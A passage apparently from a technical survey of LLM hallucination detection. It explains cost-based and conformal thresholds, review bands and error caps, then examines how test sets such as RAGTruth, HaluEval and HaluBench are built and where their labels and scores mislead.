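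The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so a developer doesn't need to express them in money. This ratio can change from one answer to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%. Similarly, a detector could use a lower threshold for answers that contain a dose than for answers that contain a job title.

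We can also use the rule to decide comparisons that F1 and balanced accuracy don't resolve. The hypothetical detector in the first section made 10 misses and 16 false alarms on 200 answers. Lowering its threshold reduced the misses to 4 but raised the false alarms to 48.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if each error costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 10 | 16 | 26 | 106 |
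| Lower | 4 | 48 | 52 | 84 |

The lower threshold has worse F1 and balanced accuracy, but it is the better choice if a miss costs more than 32/6 (about 5.3) times as much as a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to *pplx* and *gpt-6-sol*, which tied on balanced accuracy on RAGTruth. Replacing *pplx* with *gpt-6-sol* raises both the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of sound answers wrongly flagged by 25.6 percentage points. On that test set, with 1,732 sound answers and 943 hallucinated ones, the change lowers the total cost if a miss costs more than 1.84 times as much as a false alarm. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to cost more than 19 times as much.

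### When the probability is wrong

The rule requires p to be the true probability. Suppose an overconfident detector gives an answer a 5% chance of being hallucinated, but 15% of answers with that score are hallucinated. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector passes the answer when it should flag it. If the detector instead gave 95% when the true probability was 85%, it would still flag the answer, since both figures are far above the threshold. A low threshold therefore depends on accurate low probabilities, which an overconfident detector underestimates.

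The temperature correction for *jev* on HaluEval, described earlier, turns a stated probability of 0.01 into 0.26. A corrected probability of 0.1 corresponds to a stated probability of about 0.00006, so a developer who applied the cost rule to the stated probabilities would pass many answers that the rule should flag.

Probabilities also go wrong when hallucinations are more or less common in use than in the data behind the detector. Elkan proves how to correct for this, provided that only the mix of hallucinated and sound answers has changed and not the kinds of answers within each group. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the correction is

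odds in use = stated odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the original data)

If half the original answers were hallucinated but only 10% of answers are hallucinated in use, the second factor is (1/9)/1 = 1/9. A stated probability of 0.9 then becomes a corrected probability of 0.5, and a stated 0.5 becomes 0.1. A developer who wants to flag answers at a corrected probability of 0.1 should therefore set the threshold at a stated probability of 0.5.

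A more direct remedy is to use the probabilities only to rank the answers. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose ranking tends to be right. The developer tries several thresholds on labelled answers, adds up the costs as in the table above, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. If the base rate of unsupported answers in the labelled set differs from the rate in use, the developer has to weight the supported and unsupported answers to match the rate in use.

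### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Many systems have a third option besides passing or blocking an answer, which is to have a person check it. Chow worked out the best rule for setting aside uncertain cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 4, and the reviewer is always right. Each action then has an expected cost that depends on p:

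- release: 100p
- review: 4
- block: 10(1 − p)

Releasing an answer costs less than reviewing it when 100p < 4, or p < 0.04. Blocking it costs less than reviewing it when 10(1 − p) < 4, or p > 0.6. Answers with p between 0.04 and 0.6 go to the reviewer.

| p | Release | Review | Block | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 4 | 9.8 | Release |
| 0.09 | 9 | 4 | 9.1 | Review |
| 0.30 | 30 | 4 | 7 | Review |
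| 0.80 | 80 | 4 | 2 | Block |

Without a reviewer, the single threshold would be 10/110, or about 0.09. At that threshold, releasing and blocking have the same expected cost, and a review saves the most. If a review cost more than about 9.1, it would never be the cheapest action, so the review band would disappear.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer passes one in ten hallucinated answers, a review costs 4 + 10p on average. The lower limit rises only from 0.04 to 0.044, but the upper limit falls from 0.6 to 0.3, because a reviewer may pass a hallucinated answer that blocking would have stopped. The disagreement among clinicians over hallucinated sentences in medical notes suggests that reviewer error is a realistic concern.

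An overconfident detector pushes the scores of uncertain answers towards 0 and 1, so they fall outside the review band and no one checks them. The same problem affects the confidence cascades described earlier, in which a second model replaces the reviewer.

### Capping one error rate

Sometimes nobody can say what a miss costs. A common alternative, named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, is to cap one error rate and minimize the other. For a cap α on false alarms, the aim is to

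maximize the share of hallucinated answers flagged, subject to: false-alarm rate ≤ α

*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best rule. The rule divides the likelihood of an answer's score among hallucinated answers by its likelihood among sound ones, and flags the answer if this ratio is above a cutoff. If higher scores always mean a higher ratio, this is the same as a threshold on the score. The cost rule also sets a cutoff on this ratio, so a cap implies some trade-off between the costs even though the developer never states one.

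To find the threshold, a developer needs a *calibration set* of sound answers that the detector has not trained on. Suppose there are 19 of them, the four highest scores are 0.81, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.51, and the cap is 10%. For each new answer, the detector calculates a *conformal p-value*:

q = (1 + number of calibration answers that score at least as high) / (19 + 1)

It flags the answer if q is at most 0.1.

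| Score of the new answer | Calibration answers at least as high | q | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Flag |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Flag |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | Pass |

If the new answer is sound and resembles the calibration answers, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. This holds for any score, however poor. With 19 calibration answers, q can't go below 0.05, so a 1% cap would need at least 99.

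The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 19, there is a 42% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. Developers who want more certainty can set a stricter threshold. If they calibrate on 29 sound answers and flag only answers that score higher than all of them, they can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

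Capping the false alarm rate does not limit misses. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) shows this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When an existing method capped one error rate at 25%, the other came out well above 25%. If the scores of the two classes overlap heavily, no single threshold can keep both rates low. Rava and Gang's method uses two thresholds and leaves the cases in between undecided, which lets it cap both rates among the cases it does decide. The undecided cases form a review band whose edges are set by error limits instead of costs.

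### Two detectors designed to limit false alarms

A cap on the false-alarm rate is harder to keep when a detector combines several scores, because each score adds its own chance of a false alarm, just as each claim does when a single flagged claim can veto an answer. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026; first posted August 2025) presents a detector that addresses this problem.

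The detector samples 20 answers to a prompt and calculates several scores from them, including versions of semantic entropy and the average word overlap between answers. It turns each score into a conformal p-value using a calibration set of prompts that rarely lead to errors. It then sorts the K p-values from lowest to highest and flags the prompt if, for any position j,

q(j) ≤ α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × j/K

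The sum of fractions makes the limits strict enough to hold however the scores are correlated, and ε adds a margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With five scores, a 10% cap and no margin, the limits are 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. Suppose the p-values are 0.012, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The lowest is above its limit of 0.009, but the second lowest is below 0.018, so two fairly unusual scores are enough for the detector to flag the prompt, as one extremely unusual score would be.

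If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays within the cap with a probability the developer chooses. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, but it still requires new sound prompts to resemble the calibration prompts.

Li and colleagues tested the detector mostly with 1,000 calibration prompts. The table shows the share of hallucination-prone prompts the detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, next to the best single score for each model.

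| Questions | Models | Combined test | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Four models, 7 to 16 billion parameters | 86–90% | 85–89% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | The same four | 74–76% | 72–75% |
| HaluEval | The same four | 72–77% | 69–72% |
| CoQA | Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | 41% | 58% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 64% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 18% | 33% |

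The combined test was slightly ahead in the top three rows and far behind in the others, where several of the scores did little better than guessing, or worse. Its main advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which score will work. Word overlap was the best score on GSM8K but caught nothing on TriviaQA with Mistral. On HaluEval, averaging the scores did almost as well as the combined test for two of the four models.

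The way prompts were labelled limits what the cap means. For most tests, a prompt counted as sound if at least 18 of its 20 answers had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3 against the reference, a measure that often marks correct full sentences as wrong. A flag applies to the prompt, not to the answer the user sees, so if 15 of the 20 answers are right, a flag counts as a success even though the user probably received a correct answer. Like other methods based on repeated sampling, the detector also misses errors that the model repeats every time. The published tables give results at a measured false-alarm rate of 10%, so they don't show what rate the formula itself produced.

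ASK-NN takes a different approach. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, compare a model's activations for the tokens in the prompt, including any source text, with its activations for the tokens in the answer. The method pools the two sets and finds each prompt token's nearest neighbor, the token with the most similar activations. It then counts how many of these neighbors are also prompt tokens. If the two sets had the same distribution, then with n₁ prompt tokens out of n in total, the expected count would be

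n₁(n₁ − 1)/(n − 1)

For 60 prompt tokens and 40 answer tokens, that is 60 × 59/99, or about 36. A count of 55 would mean the answer's activations lie apart from the prompt's, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination. The paper also derives the variance of the count, so a developer can convert the count to a p-value and cap false alarms.

The derivation assumes that tokens are independent, but neighboring words in a sentence depend on each other. It also defines "no hallucination" as identical distributions, although a faithful answer could easily differ from its source in style or format. In a separate test on telling human writing from GPT-4's, the false-alarm rate drifted from its 5% target. Zakharov and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the labels of the two samples many times to see which counts arise by chance. Shuffling also treats the data points as interchangeable, so it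 may not correct the false-alarm rate when the data points are tokens from a single answer.

On hallucinations themselves, the paper reports only AUROC.

| Data | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (long answers to search questions) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| News summaries | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| CoQA | 0.69 | 0.78 |

An older test that counts neighbors on both sides scored within 0.03 of ASK-NN in every case, a difference inside the reported margins of error. Zakharov and colleagues say the goal is tight control of false alarms, but they measured no false-alarm rate for hallucination detection, so there is no evidence yet that ASK-NN achieves that control on this task.

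Both detectors treat an answer as sound by default and flag it only on strong evidence. HallDetect's veto and a cost rule with a threshold of 0.1 instead favor catching unsound answers. The word "asymmetric" fits all of these methods, so it doesn't show which error a method is designed to avoid.

### Capping misses

A developer who wants to cap misses instead of false alarms calibrates the threshold on hallucinated answers. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) set its threshold so that about 95% of hallucinated calibration answers scored above it. The score combined, with equal weight, embedding distance from the source, lack of entailment and the share of words with no close match in the source.

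| Test set | Source of the errors | Hallucinated answers caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers from several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The miss rate was always close to the intended 5%, but on HaluEval the detector achieved this by flagging every sound answer. Allowing 20% misses lowered the false-alarm rate there only to 90%. (The WikiBio figure is rough, since 92% of its 238 texts were hallucinated, leaving about 19 sound ones.) GPT-4o-mini as a judge had a false-alarm rate of 7% on HaluEval but missed a third of the hallucinated answers, and neither error rate was capped. A cap on one error rate holds even when the detector's score is poor, but the other error rate can then be very high.

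### Removing claims and withholding answers

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced another conformal method, *conformal factuality*, in 2024. It deletes doubtful claims from an answer until the rest are probably all supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for setting the threshold. For each of n calibration answers, the procedure takes the highest support score that any unsupported claim received. It sorts these n values from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. The system keeps only claims that score above the threshold.

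With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the position is 30, the last one, so the threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim in the set received. A single badly misjudged claim can therefore cause the system to delete most of the true claims.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* shows the effect. In it, GPT-6 Luna searched for evidence and then answered 60 questions from Natural Questions, and the threshold was set using 30 answers at a time. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

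| Target | Answers with any claim left | Fully supported, among those | Fully supported, counting empty answers | Non-empty and fully supported, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 92% | 43% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 98% | 15% |

The method meets its targets only because empty answers count as fully supported. At the 95% target, the system gives usable, fully supported answers to 15% of the questions, compared with 65% without filtering. The loss is smaller on TriviaQA, where 51% of answers remain after filtering and 96% of those are fully supported. All these figures are rough because each test has only 60 questions.

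A user may care more about the share of displayed answers that are wrong. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, cap this share by withholding uncertain answers. With a 15% cap, 14.3% of the displayed answers were wrong on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system displayed 46% of its answers on CoQA and 59% on MedMCQA. The usual conformal proof doesn't apply because withholding a correct answer can raise the share of displayed answers that are wrong. Lin and Dong's guarantee therefore holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

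Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the cap is α, even a perfect detector must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and at most 10% of displayed answers may be wrong. The system can display all 60 correct answers and at most 6.7 wrong ones, so it must withhold at least a third. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculated this minimum for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On Natural Questions they were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% cap would mean withholding at least 78% of their answers. A developer can make this calculation before choosing a detector. If the minimum is too high, only a more accurate answering model or a looser cap will lower it.

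### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees assume that new answers resemble the calibration answers. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and filtered claims written by a smaller model, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics questions. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought it back to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. When Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to others where the model's error rate was already above the cap, the system exceeded the cap in 14 of 16 cases.

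Even on familiar data, an overall rate can hide large differences between groups. If a fifth of the questions are hard, false-alarm rates of 2% on easy questions and 42% on hard ones average 10%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) notes that a single threshold for all prompts tends to be too lax on hard ones and too strict on easy ones. Its method adjusts the threshold to features of the prompt, as does the method in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). A developer without such a method can calibrate a separate threshold for each type of question, but each type then needs its own labelled answers.

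A cap on false alarms also does not limit misses. A program that flagged one answer in ten at random would satisfy a 10% cap and miss 90% of the hallucinated answers. A developer who calibrates only on sound answers cannot detect the high miss rate, because measuring it requires labelled hallucinated answers.

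## How the test sets are built, and what their scores show

Calibrating a threshold or computing a detector's F1 or AUROC requires answers already labeled as hallucinated or sound. Most of these labels come from public test sets. The sets differ in how their errors were obtained, how much text is labeled and, sometimes, what "hallucinated" means. Some of the highest scores in the literature result more from these choices than from the detectors.

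### Natural, elicited and inserted errors

Belikova and Rykov group test sets by whether their errors are natural, elicited or inserted. For natural errors, the maker gives a model an ordinary task, such as summarizing the transit item, and has people look for mistakes in the output. For elicited errors, the maker sets up conditions in which the model is likely to make mistakes. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the passage that a question is about, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user questions that tend to cause errors. For inserted errors, the maker deliberately writes mistakes or has a program or model write them, such as a summary in which Hsu votes "for" the plan instead of "against" it.

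Natural errors most resemble the ones a detector has to catch in use, but collecting them can require people to read many answers. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 answered 989 questions from supplied passages, and annotators found hallucinations in only 48 of the answers. At that rate, people would have to read about 2,060 answers to find 100 with hallucinations. Eliciting errors raises the rate, but it overrepresents the kind of failure that the conditions provoke.

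Test-set builders who insert errors deliberately can make as many as they want, and each error comes with a label. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* points out that these labels can be wrong in both directions. A model told to write a false answer sometimes writes a true one, and answers labeled sound may contain natural errors that nobody looked for. Inserted errors can also have a distinctive style, which a detector can learn to recognize.

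Reviewers sometimes disagree about where a test set's errors came from. Belikova and Rykov's survey classifies FAVABench as synthetic, while *Rethinking Evaluation* marks FAVABench's errors as natural.

FalseSum, one of the sets used to test HallDetect, shows how to insert errors without making the sentences clumsy. Utama and colleagues built each example in four steps, starting from a news article and a correct summary sentence.

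1. A program extracts the actions, people and things mentioned in the article and the summary.
2. It blanks out some of these phrases in the summary.
3. It removes the correct phrases from the list of possible replacements.
4. A language model trained to complete summaries fills the gaps. A code in its input tells it either to reuse material from the article or to invent something.

Suppose the correct summary is "Council member Hsu voted against the light-rail plan". If the program blanks out the name, the model might substitute another person from the item and write "Mayor Ortiz voted against the light-rail plan". If the program blanks out "light rail" in "The council approved $4.2 million for light rail", the model might invent "a downtown stadium". Because the model writes the whole sentence, it can adjust the grammar to fit the new phrase, which a simple word swap can't do. The procedure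 still assigns the label automatically, so if the model replaced "the council" with "local lawmakers", the summary would remain true but be labelled "false".

### What the labels apply to

Test sets also differ in how much text each label covers. A label can apply to a whole answer, a sentence, an atomic claim or a *span* (a marked stretch of words). Whole-answer labels are enough to test a filter that blocks bad answers, but smaller units must be labelled to check whether a detector found the error or flagged the answer for the wrong reason.

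Belikova and Rykov express a detector's score as an average over the test set:

score = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

Here d is the detector, x the user's request, y the answer, E the evidence and ℓ the label. Π converts the detector's output into the unit the test uses, for example by applying a threshold or a veto, and μ is the measure, such as F1. Two published scores are directly comparable only if the answers, labels, conversion and measure are similar enough. The conversion can differ even between two detectors on the same test set, because a detector that scores claims separately needs a rule for combining its scores, unlike one that judges the whole answer.

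An experiment with Mu-SHROOM shows how much the choice of measure matters when scoring spans. Several people marked the hallucinated words in each of 154 English answers. Belikova and Rykov treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the others' marks.

| Measure | Against text that most of the others marked | Against text that any of the others marked |
|---|---|---|
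| Exact match of spans (F1) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Overlap of characters (F1) | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The same human marks score anywhere from 0.071 to 0.750, depending on the scoring method. Exact matching penalizes someone who marks "1950" when another person marks "in 1950". Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which gives credit for any mark that lies inside a reference span. This can be far too lenient, because marking one character in every span scores a perfect 1.000 while covering about 3% of the hallucinated text. They recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

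The share of hallucinated answers in a test set can distort a comparison just as badly. *Rethinking Evaluation* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three question-answering sets, including its own new set, TRIVIA+, and tested it on held-out answers from each. The table adds two columns calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Test set | Share hallucinated | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of the detector | Balanced accuracy |
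|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.996 | 99.6% |
| RAGTruth, questions only | About 18% | 0.30 | 0.671 | About 81% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.663 | About 74% |

The detector's F1 was about the same on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Its balanced accuracy was about 7 points higher on RAGTruth, where hallucinated answers were rarer and a high F1 was therefore harder to reach. On both measures, there is a large gap between HaluEval, whose errors were inserted, and the other two sets, whose errors occurred naturally.

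### Six test sets compared

The table describes six sets that researchers often use to test detectors. The HaluBench row refers to a sample used in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026).

| Test set | Size | Origin of the errors | Labeler | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 235 news summaries | Natural, from older summarizers | Crowd workers, sentence by sentence | Small, and current models write differently |
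| TofuEval | About 1,500 summaries of interviews and council meetings | Natural, from language models | Professional annotators, sentence by sentence | The base rate changes with the unit: about a fifth of sentences, but 30–46% of summaries |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 research questions with expert labels | None, since it contains no model answers | Experts, who chose "yes", "no" or "maybe" | Researchers must devise their own hallucination labels |
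| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Natural, from six models of 2023 | Two annotators per answer, who marked spans | Many missing labels |
| HaluEval | 20,000 answers in the question-answering part | Inserted by ChatGPT | The recipe: an answer is false if ChatGPT was asked to make it false | The wording can reveal the label |
| HaluBench | 500 answers in the sample | Free model answers, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu | An automated judge | A word-matching control does better than chance |

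To test a detector on PubMedQA, a researcher might turn each "yes" or "no" label into a sentence such as "Yes, the treatment works" and count the opposite sentence as a hallucination. The researcher also has to decide what to do with the "maybe" labels. Two papers that report results on PubMedQA may therefore have tested their detectors on different data.

### How RAGTruth was labeled

RAGTruth has become a standard test of faithfulness because it is large and its errors occurred naturally. Niu and colleagues had six models perform three tasks: answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarize news articles, and describe restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp data. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields. Two marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed answers on which they differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8%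 of answers and 78.8% of spans.

The annotators sorted hallucinations into conflicts with the source and baseless additions, and labeled each as evident or subtle. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures and 20 to 32 weeks as a good time. The model gives 20 to 32 weeks as the best time. This counts as an evident conflict, although every number in the answer also appears in the source.

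A true statement that the model adds counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it, but it gets an extra label so that researchers can apply a different rule. Another label covers blank fields in the Yelp data. For example, if the outdoor seating field is blank and the model writes that the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the answer counts as hallucinated.

Hallucination rates differ widely across the three tasks. Annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of the venue descriptions, compared with about 30% of the answers and summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* warns that features of RAGTruth's construction may correlate with its labels, and the published counts show how much a detector could gain from using those features. The two rules below do not use the answer's content.

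| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every venue description | 69% | 56% | 19% | 68% |
| Flag every venue description by Llama 2 or Mistral | 89% | 48% | 4% | 72% |

A trained detector could learn something close to the first rule from the format of the Yelp data alone, and the models' writing styles might help it approximate the second. Separate scores for each task and each model would reveal such a shortcut, which a single average over the whole set hides.

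### Relabeling RAGTruth

Two projects have since found that the original annotators missed many errors. In 2025 the company Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++, for which two annotators independently rechecked 408 of the answers and summaries. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relabeled 2,675 answers from the test portion, including the venue descriptions. A language model first judged the answers, and its judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these independently and settled their differences by discussion. The resulting set, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original. It marks errors in 676 answers that previously had none marked.

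The new labels cover many small errors. In one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". Generalizations that went further than the source were the most common new error, making up 39% of the added spans. Another 25% were numerical and logical slips, and 18% were tentative inferences that the model had restated as facts.

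These labels could change the assessment of the two judges from the first section. Liu, Xue and colleagues also used 2,675 RAGTruth answers, of which 943 were hallucinated under the original labels. If both groups used the same answers, about 1,580 are hallucinated under the new labels. *pplx* flagged about 701 answers, so it would have caught at most 44% of the hallucinated ones, compared with 68.5% under the original labels. *gpt-6-sol* flagged about 1,386 answers and could have caught up to 87%. Many of its 499 flags counted as false alarms may have been correct.

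RAGTruth-Enhance has weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues built it to evaluate their own detector, which, like the relabelling, relies on a language model. They kept the old labels wherever the language model agreed with them, after checking a sample of 70 such answers and finding over 98% correct. Errors that both the model and the original annotators tend to overlook could still be missing from the labels, and detectors built on similar models would tend to overlook the same errors.

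The two relabeled sets also rank models differently. Yu and colleagues ran their detector with GPT-4o mini and then with GLM-4.7, an open model.

| Model inside the detector | F1 on RAGTruth++ | F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.845 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.887 | 0.795 |

GLM-4.7's recall was at least 98% on both sets, but its precision was 81% on RAGTruth++ and 66% on RAGTruth-Enhance. Some of the difference may come from the venue descriptions, which RAGTruth++ leaves out. Even so, a developer who consulted only one set would choose a different model depending on which set it was.

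New answers can be as useful as better labels, because the six models that wrote RAGTruth's answers are all obsolete. *LEMON* (2026) extends the set with answers from Mistral-Nemo 12B and two Qwen2.5 models. A larger Qwen model marked the errors, using RAGTruth's original instructions for judges. The researchers checked a sample and found that most of its flags were correct and clear misses were rare, but it flagged too much in question answering and the venue descriptions. A detector that flags sparingly would therefore appear to miss more errors on these answers than it does.

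### Twenty-two detectors and a word-matching control

Hussain and Kantarcioglu set out to measure how much of the reported progress comes from faults in the test sets. They ran 22 detectors on six test sets with one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested a few detectors on 11 other models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but only on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Most detectors use a model's probabilities, repeated answers or activations. The new detector, DRIFT, is a linear classifier that uses the changes in activations between four of the model's upper layers.

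Four of the sets come with prepared right and wrong answers: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say these answers appear in the model's prompt. To test whether the wording reveals the label, they built a control that has no access to the model. It compares texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words.

The table gives the AUROC of the control and five of the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B.

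| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | None | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
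| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluEval, DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 is slightly below the control's 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write fresh answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62. The wording of the prepared answers probably explains most of this fall, though the fresh answers may also contain errors that are harder to detect. That wording does not help every detector, since SAPLMA, which also classifies activations, was close to chance on the prepared answers.

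The control's score of 0.98 is harder to interpret, because its published formula compares the false answer with the reference answer and so gives one number for the pair rather than a score for each answer. If the program compared every answer with the reference, the sound answers would match perfectly, since they are the reference answers. The control would then have had access to the reference answers, which DRIFT did not. DRIFT's drop in score on fresh answers is therefore better evidence of a fault in HaluEval than the control's score is.

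Activation classifiers scored highest on HaluBench. DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B, and each averaged about 0.88 over the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present HaluBench as free of the wording problem, and one of their figures shows the control scoring about 0.50 on it. However, their main results table lists 0.77. If 0.77 is right, the label can be predicted fairly well from wording on HaluBench too, and the two classifiers beat the control by only 0.14. In a separate experiment, DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench and 0.507 on RAGTruth, so HaluEval and HaluBench may share some cue that RAGTruth lacks. An automated judge also assigned HaluBench's labels, so a detector can raise its score by predicting the judge's mistakes.

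The RAGTruth results contain a plainer contradiction. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance, but the table lists 0.78 for activation variance, which measures how much the activations differ across ten sampled answers, and 0.39 for PRISM. With 153 answers in one class and 347 in the other, a detector that guessed would score between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests. Even with a fifth as many answers, the range would be only about 0.38 to 0.62. A score of 0.78 is very unlikely to be luck, so either the table contains an error or activation variance did better than chance.

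The other detectors may also have scored low because Llama 3.3 was reading answers it had not written. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers from six 2023 models, none of which is among the twelve in this study. If Llama 3.3 only read those answers, its activations reflected how it processed another model's text, and a near-chance result would be weak evidence about whether a model's activations reveal its own errors. RAGTruth is not too hard for all detectors, since judges that compare the answer with the source reach a balanced accuracy of up to 83% on the original labels.

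Activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far below chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to common misconceptions, which the model repeats with little variation. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but a developer would have to know in advance which kind of error to expect.

### Absent from the reference, or contradicted by it

A label can be wrong because the person or program that assigned it used a criterion other than the test's. When the reference is a short answer such as a date, the faithfulness and factual-correctness criteria from the first section give different results for any true detail the model adds. Valjakka and colleagues measured how often automatic labelers use the wrong criterion.

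Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking each against the reference answer and then, if that didn't settle it, against other sources. A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The first person labeled 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as sound.

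Valjakka and colleagues then had several kinds of program label the same answers. The judges were told either to count anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, or to distinguish missing information from contradictions and allow true additions. The table shows the published error counts, summed over the three models that produced the answers.

| Labeler | Misses (of 401) | False alarms (of 499) |
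|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, threshold 0.5 | 6 (1%) | 468 (94%) |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 195 (49%) | 63 (13%) |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 123 (31%) | 146 (29%) |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 4 (1%) | 381 (76%) |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 47 (12%) | 76 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 43 (11%) | 84 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 58 (14%) | 54 (11%) |
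| Llama 3 8B, factual prompt | 260 (65%) | 26 (5%) |

Almost all of the entailment classifier's errors were false alarms, because it checks whether the reference entails the full answer, and a reference of one or two words rarely entails a sentence. Flagging such answers is correct in a faithfulness test, but it makes the labels useless for testing factual correctness.

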